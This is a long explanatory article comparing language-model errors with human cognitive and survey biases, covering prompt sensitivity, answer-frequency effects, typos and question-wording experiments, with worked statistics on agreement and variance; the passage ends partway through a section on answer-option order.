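# Where the mistakes of language models resemble human cognitive errors: question wording, frequent answers and the middle of long texts

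## What is being compared, and when is a resemblance real?

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models. Some of the mistakes models make look like ones that psychologists and survey researchers described in people decades ago. Models and people could be making these mistakes for the same reason. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, or it could come from the human writing in the models' training text.

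Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, pointed out three such likenesses. Schneier is a security technologist and Sanders a data scientist, and their essay appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2025. The pairings are these:

- A small change to a question can produce a very different answer from a model, a problem known as prompt sensitivity. Pollsters know the same trouble, since the phrasing of a poll question can move the result a good deal.
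- Models lean towards words that were common in their training text, for instance answering "America" when the question concerns a less familiar place. This may be a version of the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.
- Some models make better use of facts at the beginning and end of a long document than of facts in the middle, much as people remember the two ends of a list best.

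Schneier and Sanders qualify their comparisons about availability and long documents with "perhaps", and most of their essay argues that model mistakes are unlike human ones. Human mistakes cluster by subject, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. That person will also often answer "I don't know" when asked about calculus. Fatigue and distraction make human mistakes more frequent in predictable ways. They say model mistakes are spread evenly across subjects and made with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

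Whether model errors resemble human ones matters for choosing safeguards. Casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams count instruments before closing a patient, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. Schneier and Sanders argue that safeguards like these should carry over to models wherever model errors are human-like, and that other errors need new safeguards. For example, they suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human employee would find intolerable. But some safeguards depend on the cause of a mistake, as rotating dealers works because long shifts cause errors. Such a safeguard may not carry over to a model mistake that looks human but has a different cause.

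### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From this sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might put a probability of 0.90 on "Canberra" and 0.07 on "Sydney", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software then either takes the most probable token or samples one, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next one.

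With sampling on, this model would answer "Sydney" to the same question in about seven runs out of a hundred. An experimenter who tries each of two wordings only once can therefore mistake random variation for an effect of wording.

A model's context is all the text available to it when it answers: the instructions, the question, any attached document and the part of the answer already written. The context window is the maximum length of the context. The model uses the context through attention, an operation that gives each earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens according to their weights. A sentence in a long document can therefore be in the context and still contribute almost nothing to the answer.

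In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Instruction tuning then turns the model into an assistant, often using human ratings of its answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjectured that pretraining does more to shape a model's basic nature because it lasts so much longer, and they left instruction tuning out of their analysis. This omission matters for comparisons with people because a model's habit could come from either stage.

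Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can change the behaviour under study. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods from cognitive science, describes an experiment in which models chose between gambles. Models that wrote out their reasoning almost always took the gamble with the highest expected value. Without the written steps, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all. Whether a model shows a bias may therefore depend on whether it could write out its reasoning first.

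### What counts as a bias

In psychology, a *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from a norm. Systematic means that the answers repeatedly lean in the same direction, rather than erring at random. The norm is the standard that makes an answer right or wrong. For judgement and choice, it usually comes from probability theory, logic or expected utility theory, which ranks options by the value of their outcomes weighted by probability. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built their research programme on showing that people violate such standards systematically.

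Probability theory gives the cleanest example. The chance that it rains tomorrow and the chance that it does not must add up to 1:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 55%, the two add up to 115% instead of 100%, and a psychologist can show that the estimates are incoherent without knowing tomorrow's weather. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, also systematically broke identities like this one, in a pattern resembling the human one. People also more readily call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, although validity does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. Models show the same tendency.

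Each of the Schneier and Sanders pairings has a different norm. For a fact in the middle of a document, the norm is the document, and for a question about a place or a frequency, it is the truth about the world. An opinion question has no correct answer, so the only available norm is consistency between answers to questions with the same meaning. An error can then only be a difference between replies to two wordings, and if the wordings differ even slightly in meaning, there may be no error at all. Survey researchers speak of *response bias* when the form of a question, rather than the respondent's opinion, systematically shifts the answers.

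### Four tests of a resemblance

Suppose that a group of people and a group of models answer the same 100 arithmetic questions. A group fails a question when most of its members get it wrong, and each group fails 30. Half of the questions are long and half are short. Within each length, half of the questions have an answer that is common in ordinary text, such as 30 or 100, and half have a rarer one.

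| Questions | Failed by people | Failed by models |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 30 |
| The 50 long ones | 25 | 15 |
| The 50 short ones | 5 | 15 |
| The 50 with a common answer | 15 | 4 |
| The 50 with a rare answer | 15 | 26 |
| All 100, with a spelling mistake added to each | 30 | 45 |

The equal error rates in the top row conceal two quite different ways of failing. Length is what trips people up, while the models stumble over rare answers. Suppose also that only nine questions defeat both groups. Nine may sound like some common ground, but chance alone would produce it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the formula for two respondents who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and whose errors have nothing to do with each other. They will both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

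c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With both at 0.7, this comes to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The two groups in the example agree on exactly 58 questions, 49 right and nine wrong. To measure agreement beyond chance, Geirhos and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the chance share from the observed share c_obs and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

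Here κ is 0. If the two groups had failed 24 of the same questions, they would have agreed on 88 questions and κ would have been about 0.71, with each group's error rate still at 30%.

Overlap between errors is one symptom. To judge whether a human bias has a real counterpart in a model, it helps to ask for more:

- *Same direction.* Do the answers lean the same way? Suppose that wrong answers in both groups tend to be too high. Then the models pass. It is a weak test, because where an effect can only go up or down, a coin toss would pass it half the time.
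- *Same limits.* Does whatever leaves people unmoved also leave models unmoved? The spelling mistakes make no difference to people and push the models from 30 failures to 45, so the models fail.
- *Same moderators.* A moderator is a condition that strengthens or weakens an effect. Length is a strong moderator for people and irrelevant to the models; with the rarity of the answer it is the other way round. The models fail again.
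- *Same cause.* Suppose that people lose track of intermediate sums, and that pencil and paper cure most of their errors on long questions. If the models' errors come from how often certain numbers occur in the training text, pencil and paper is no remedy for them.

The test of cause is the hardest to run because it requires an intervention. Researchers can intervene on a model more freely than on a person, at least when they have access to its internals. They can change the training data, or use activation patching, in which they replace the values at chosen points inside the network and record how the output changes.

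The case for looking past success rates comes from the study of animal minds. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) point out that many different processes can produce the same behaviour. They recommend comparing errors and biases, which reveal more about the process than successes do.

Image recognition has the longest record of such comparisons. Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures for a fifth of a second each, had them choose among 16 categories, and ran 16 standard image-recognition networks on the same pictures. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed among themselves even more. κ between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.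 Newer systems do better. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found the most consistently human-like errors in networks trained on images and text together, but no network's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's. Agreement between people is the right ceiling for any such comparison. The difficulty of the material also matters, because easy pictures produce too few errors to compare, and when pictures are so degraded that people are guessing, their errors have no pattern to match.

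Puzzles give a similar result. *H-ARC* (2024) compared people with systems built on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o on puzzles whose answer is a grid of coloured squares. Wrong answers from people and machines were about equally far from the correct grid, but the errors were of different kinds. Between a quarter and a third of people's wrong answers had the wrong height or width, compared with about one in ten of the machines' wrong answers.

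Pretraining text includes psychology textbooks and articles, so a language model that gives the "human" answer in a famous experiment may be reproducing the published result. Networks that only sort pictures don't have this problem. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes the general problem as "approximate retrieval". Researchers can guard against it by testing models on new items that appear nowhere in print.

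### Same behaviour from different machinery

"Same cause" can mean several things. Cognitive scientists usually distinguish them using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr described in 1982: the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Ku and colleagues illustrate the levels with bird flight. Aerodynamics defines the problem, different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers produce those movements.

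Two systems can produce the same output in different ways. Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures for sorting a list, always return the same list but use different steps. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

Researchers understand some levels of a language model better than others. They know the problem it was trained to solve, because engineers wrote down the training objective, and they know the hardware it runs on. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that billions of automatically tuned parameters make the procedure in between very hard to recover. A claim of deep resemblance in any of the three pairings would have to hold at the level of this procedure, where direct evidence is scarcest.

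Researchers can partly explain a system's behaviour without knowing the procedure that produces it. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) describes rational analysis, a method that predicts behaviour from the statistical structure of the environment rather than from an assumed structure of the mind. The researcher states the system's goal, models its environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about its computing limits, works out the best possible behaviour and checks it against the data. *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) calls this purposive explanation and contrasts it with mechanistic explanation, which examines the system's internal workings. For example, people may forget facts less because storage fails than because those facts are unlikely to be needed again.

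McCoy and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to models. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the question. In a task with exactly one right answer, this factor should make no difference, because P(input | output) would be zero for every other answer. A trained network never estimates that term perfectly, so several answers keep a nonzero probability, and those that are more common as text have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues use the formula to predict which errors to expect, without assuming that a model actually multiplies these terms.

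The prediction held for the 2023 version of GPT-4. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number that appears less often in text. A person who can count 30 letters would not have this trouble with 29. Schneier and Sanders write that model errors come at "seemingly random times". The counting result suggests that some errors seem random because they depend on how often the answer appears in text, which few people would think to check. Model errors can even be less scattered than people's. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), a study of recognising mental states from photographs of eyes, GPT-4o's wrong answers were more concentrated on particular options than people's were.

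Rational analysis shows how a resemblance can be real at one level and absent at another. Common answers are right more often than rare ones, so any system that must respond under uncertainty does well to favour them. People and models might both do so because they face similar problems, even if their mechanisms have nothing in common. But systems that face the same problem can still behave differently. Chater and Oaksford give the example of the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of places. Many routes are nearly as short as the best one but look nothing like it or each other. Anyone who claims that an error has the same cause in people and models therefore has to specify the level. Finding that both are adapted to the same statistics is a much weaker result than finding that both use the same procedure, and it gives less reason to expect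 that a remedy that works on people will work on a model.

### Two ways to misjudge the comparison

Anthropomorphism is the easier mistake to make, because people who see a familiar output may assume that the familiar human process produced it. If a model answers "America" too often, that alone is no evidence that America "came to mind" first, since the phrase describes an experience of ease in recall.

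The opposite mistake is to conclude from a strange failure that the ability is missing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) addresses this with a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does on a given occasion (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect the object to fall and that poor motor control hides this knowledge when they handle toys. Sometimes a fairer test confirms a real difference in competence. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

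Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons and gives three ways to get them: put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, or adapt the task to each so that it measures the same thing.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models and name two errors. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a failure always shows missing competence, when something incidental to the task may have caused it. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's solution because it differs from the human one, even when it works just as generally. A study of sentences with clauses nested inside clauses illustrates the risk of auxiliary oversight. People handled these sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples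 into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

Studies of bias can go wrong in the same way. If a model's answers shift with the wording only when it must reply with a single letter, or only when it has no room for intermediate steps, the answer format may have produced the effect. Millière and Rathkopf write that models, like people, can be right for the wrong reasons, and can also be "wrong for the wrong reasons".

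The human side of the comparison needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Someone who finds it bizarre that a model changes its answer when a question is reworded may be comparing it with an ideal respondent, since real people's answers also change with wording. Models should be compared with data from real people, on the same items and under conditions as similar as the experimenter can make them.

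## How far does harmless rewording change a model's answers?

Questions with a correct answer give the clearest test of prompt sensitivity. "Multiply 7 by 8" and "What is 7 times 8?" both have the answer 56, so a model that gets only one of them right has made a mistake. Researchers usually use benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. They change the wording or layout, try to keep the meaning the same, and count how many answers are still right.

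### Large effects in early models

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. They varied the separator after a label such as "Passage", the capitalization of the label, and the spacing between parts of the prompt. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten layouts and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, changed by 76 points. A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

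In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions given to 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million results. One model dropped from first place to ninth on a task when the instruction changed. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" cut the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Because the same edit had opposite effects on two closely related models, this looks more like instability than a systematic bias.

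### How much of the effect came from the scoring?

Nobody can mark millions of answers by hand, so these studies used automatic shortcuts. For many tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching, in which a program compares the output with the answer key character by character. It may reject "The answer is B" because the key has only "B". Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, also called log-likelihood scoring. A program reads the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the highest as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. If a new layout makes the model likely to begin with "The correct option is", the options themselves may share very little probability, and their ranking may be a poor guide to what the model would have answered.

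Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether scoring shortcuts had created the sensitivity to rewording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The first was the usual shortcut, which for multiple-choice questions meant log-likelihood scoring. In the second, another model received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

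The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation across the 12 templates of 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with judging by meaning. Judging by meaning also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artifact of measurement.

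Two further results support them. On a mathematics benchmark, a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judging model did. Human annotators who marked a sample of the replies also largely agreed with the judging model. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports related evidence that scoring each answer option by its best paraphrase, rather than one fixed phrasing, narrowed the measured gaps between languages.

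But the artifact doesn't explain all of the variation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation for the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The human annotators also marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 of these questions. Its replies were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these differences.

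### How 20 answers can flip while accuracy stays at 80%

A stable average is compatible with a lot of movement underneath. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions in wording A and again in wording B:

| | Right in B | Wrong in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong in A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the rewording, yet 20 of the 100 answers have changed between right and wrong. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The two sets of results agree on 80 questions, and chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. These changes don't affect the benchmark score, but they matter to someone who needs an answer to a single question.

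Real models show the same pattern, usually with some net loss of accuracy. Navarro Carranza (2025) found in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* that two small models lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions, although paraphrasing also corrected some wrong answers. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8. The model that lost 6 points more often swapped one wrong answer for another.

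Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question alongside the original. On average, the models answered 15% to 30% of the questions differently depending on the wording. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues had found that rewording instructions did change model rankings.

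There is also little sign that some wordings are bad in general. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributes 54% of the variability on individual questions to the interaction between wording and question. A wording that helps on one question hurts on another, which is why the changes cancel out in the average.

### Newer models

In the most systematic recent test, *Brittlebench* (first released in March 2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the questions of standard benchmarks in four ways and measured the loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice sets. The table gives the accuracy points lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six sets.

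| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, which fits Hua and colleagues' view that newer models handle rewording well. Damage to the words themselves harmed performance far more. GPT-5 did worse on paraphrases, but it ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that machine paraphrases may be easier for models than the ways real people vary their language.

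*Brittlebench* also separates two sources of variation in whether an answer is right:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item comes from some questions being harder than others, and V_prompt from the model answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. In the 100-question example, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The model answers the 20 unstable questions correctly half the time, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which makes V_prompt about 31% of the total. Romanou and colleagues report that V_prompt makes up more than 25% of the total for the commercial models and roughly half for most open ones. These shares are upper bounds, because each version ran only once and some of the changes may be sampling noise.

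Irrelevant text can also change a model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions and ran each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without it. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on one broad benchmark fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by an average of 26 points after a correction for sampling noise. GPT-5.5's average accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10 points. Even a small amount of written reasoning sharply reduced the effect on GPT-5.4.

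Unstable answers cause the most worry in medicine, where the evidence is uneven. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that models may change a diagnosis when someone rewords the case. The experiment behind this warning used older models, including GPT-3.5, and samples of 100 questions. Changing the sentence structure modestly reduced the share of valid responses, from 98–99% to 93–95%. Some of the rewording also changed the meaning. For example, one listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

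In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (October 2026), rewording a question changed a database system's accuracy by −0.3 to +1.3 points, while a typing error in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. *AusClinBench* (October 2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, reports that ten models gave consistent answers to between 67% and 93% of reworded questions. These percentages are rough because the test used only 15 questions. When one model ran twice on identical text, 97% of its answers matched, so random variation probably explains only a small part of the inconsistency.

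### Why form matters to a predictor of text

In human writing, form is good evidence of what comes next. Lettered options followed by "Answer:" usually precede a single letter, while the same question in an online forum may precede three chatty sentences, a guess or a joke. Using these cues helps a network predict text, so pretraining rewards sensitivity to them. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of psychological tests for models, makes the point that a model conditions on every part of a prompt, and nothing separates the part that matters to the researcher from the rest.

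Usually the content of the question outweighs these cues. A shift of a few hundredths in probability doesn't matter when a model puts 0.97 on the right option, but it can reverse the answer when the model puts 0.48 on one option and 0.46 on another. This would explain why Gemma-2 was so much steadier on school science than on GPQA-Diamond. Zhang and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation. Irrelevant text had a larger effect on questions where a model was already uncertain, although the correlation was modest (0.21) and uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Ambiguity in the question itself made no difference.

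Instruction tuning should weaken the effect, because its training sets include many wordings of the same task, but it seems to do so only partly. Sadrieh compared the adjustments that different wordings of an instruction produce during training and found that at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions for 57% of the adjustable parameters. Averaging these adjustments cancels part of what the model could have learned.

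Memorisation may also contribute. If a benchmark question appeared in the pretraining text, its original wording has an advantage over a paraphrase. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this because older benchmarks tended to show more losses under paraphrase, but the trend across six benchmarks wasn't statistically significant.

### Typos, in models and in human readers

A typo, unlike a paraphrase, can turn a common word into a sequence of tokens that was rare in the model's training text. The word "reason" is common enough to have its own token, but "reaspn" is not, so the software breaks it into pieces, perhaps "re", "asp" and "n".

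Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a one-letter typo in 10% of the words in a prompt. On school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when the typos used neighbouring keys and to 56.9% when they swapped letters. Adding "um" and "you know" left it at 84.0%, so longer prompts weren't the cause. Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighbouring-key typos and 5.0 to swapped letters. With reasoning switched on, it lost more, 14.7 and 8.7 points. In *Brittlebench*, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from word-level damage only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

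The open models gave a disproportionate share of their attention to the damaged tokens. Zhu and colleagues tried to repair this by giving a model the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the damaged tokens in place, but this lowered accuracy further. Restoring both the attention pattern and the tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models. Spell-checking was unreliable because it can replace a damaged word with a fluent but wrong one.

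Part of the loss on mathematics problems is not a fair measure of the models, because some typos change the problem itself. If a swap turns 48 into 84, nobody could recover the original number. Of the problems they had solved without typos, the models failed 77% when swapped letters or digits damaged a number. They still failed 33% when the numbers were intact, and a human reader would get past most of those typos.

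Zhu and colleagues call such typos "transparent to human readers" but did not test this on people. People can tolerate misspellings, but they read more slowly. In 2006 the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read sentences with jumbled letters. Reading speed fell by about 11% when the letters were jumbled inside the words and by about 36% when they were at the beginning.

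Typos hurt both people and models, but in different ways. People mostly lose time, because they can slow down and look again. A model that answers at once can't do this, and a reasoning model can take longer but still starts from the broken tokens. The moderators also differ, since the position of the typo within the word matters a great deal for people, while the familiarity of the resulting tokens seems to matter for models. Zhu and colleagues found that character confusions typical of scanned text broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet hardly affected a larger Llama model, apparently because the resulting tokens followed patterns from its training. On this evidence, the resemblance fails the tests of moderators and cause.

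### Asking in several wordings and combining the answers

Schneier and Sanders' suggestion of asking a model the same thing repeatedly in different words follows naturally from these results. If errors depend on the pairing of wording and question, a vote over several wordings should cancel some of them. Suppose that a model gets a question right in 70% of possible wordings, and that the wordings succeed or fail independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

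0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and a majority of five with probability 0.837. But if the model is right in only 40% of wordings, the figures fall to 0.352 and 0.317. Voting makes the answer more stable in both cases and more accurate only in the first. Real wordings aren't independent either, so the gains will usually be smaller than this.

Combining several answers to offset the effect of wording requires asking the question with different wordings. Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five lines of reasoning for each question and took the majority answer. Accuracy typically rose by less than three points, and consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Sadrieh describes an earlier method, Ask Me Anything, that does vary the wording. It turns each input into several differently phrased questions and combines the replies, and it outperformed a single hand-tuned prompt.

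Getting different answers to reworded versions of a question is a useful warning that the answer is fragile, but getting the same answer each time is weaker evidence that it is right. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among the smaller models, the more consistent ones were less accurate (−0.51), because some weak models gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded.

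Averaging over five wordings requires five runs of the model for each question and leaves the model itself as sensitive to wording as before. Sadrieh instead reduced the sensitivity itself by resolving the conflicts between wordings during training. This nearly halved the variation on individual questions in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

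## Do models react to survey wording as people do?

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording on opinion questions with a split ballot. They divide a sample at random, give each part a different version of the question and compare the percentages. They have run such experiments since the 1940s, and the results provide a good human baseline for models.

### Response biases in people

In an experiment published in 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether their country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches and 75% would not allow them. If the questions were exact opposites, these figures would be equal. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, support for a ban had fallen, but the gap remained. In 1974, about 28% would forbid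 such speeches and about 44% would not allow them.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% agreed with the reverse statement. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick has estimated the typical effect at around 10%.

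The order of the answer options also matters. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, used an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. A third of the sample saw the list in reverse order. The table gives the share who picked each quality.

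| Quality | Place in the standard list | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Good manners ranked fifth among the 13 qualities in one version and eleventh in the other. Order had almost no effect when the same people then picked the three least important qualities, perhaps because they already knew the list and had fewer items to choose from.

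Schuman and Presser also found that offering a middle position typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, and that offering "don't know" raised the share who gave no opinion by about 20 points. Without that option, many of these people give an opinion anyway, which researchers call opinion floating.

### Why the form of a question affects people

Psychologists usually divide answering a survey question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to one of the options. Doing this carefully takes effort and gains the respondent little. Krosnick proposes that many people therefore *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. They may take the first acceptable option, agree because agreeing is easy, or choose "don't know" without searching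 their memory. Satisficing should be most common when the question is hard, the respondent finds such thinking difficult or motivation is low.

This theory predicts different order effects for reading and listening. When people read the options on a printed card, they think most about the first ones and are still occupied with them when they reach the later ones, which favours early options (primacy). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the previous one and the longest pause follows the last, so late options have the advantage (recency). The 1984 experiment used cards and found primacy, which was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. Order effects are also larger among older people, especially in telephone surveys, which fits the decline of working memory with age.

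Some response biases come from how people interpret a question rather than from mental shortcuts. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so a person with no strong view may answer no both when asked whether to forbid something and when asked whether to allow it. People also treat the form of a question as information. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes how renumbering a 0-to-10 scale as −5 to +5 can shift the answers, because respondents assume that the researcher chose the numbers to convey something.

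### Five biases and three controls

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues ran one of the first systematic comparisons with models in 2023. They assembled 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each consisting of an original and an altered version. Some alterations produce a known bias in people:

- turning a neutral choice into an invitation to agree
- swapping "allow" and "forbid"
- reversing the order of the options
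- adding or removing "don't know"
- adding or removing a middle option

The other alterations were controls that leave people's answers essentially unchanged: a typo, two swapped letters, or scrambled letters inside words. Nine models answered each version 50 times, and the researchers measured how far the answers shifted in the direction that people's answers do. A human-like model's answers would shift that way for all five biases and stay the same on the controls.

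No model reacted to survey wording as people do. Some moved in the human direction on some of the five biases, but none did on all five, and typos or scrambled letters changed every model's answers. Every model therefore failed the test of same limits, even where it passed the test of same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) highlights another of the study's findings, that training on human ratings made models less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to the ones that don't.

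These models belonged to the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The acquiescence test also had a flaw, as Braun (2025) points out in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. It used negative questions, with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" or "no" to such a question can be ambiguous.

Newer models remain sensitive to typos in opinion questions. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine models. Each model answered the original and 11 altered versions of each question 25 times, for 167,400 answers in all. Typos and paraphrases changed the answers of every model to some extent. The most stable, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often gave exactly the same distribution of answers as they had to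 the original wording on more than half of the questions. The smallest Llama model did so on fewer than 5%. This gap exaggerates the advantage of size, because small models answered more randomly even when the question stayed the same, and a model that answers randomly will rarely produce an identical set of 25 answers twice.

### The order of the options and their labels

Models' answers also depend on the order of the options, but often for a reason that has no human counterpart. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. For each question, they read off the probability that the model assigned to the letters "A", "B" and so on. They then assigned the answers to the letters in every possible order,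 or in a large sample of orders, and averaged. If a question has k options, a model that cares only about content should choose each letter with an average probability of 1/k, so they defined

A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/k

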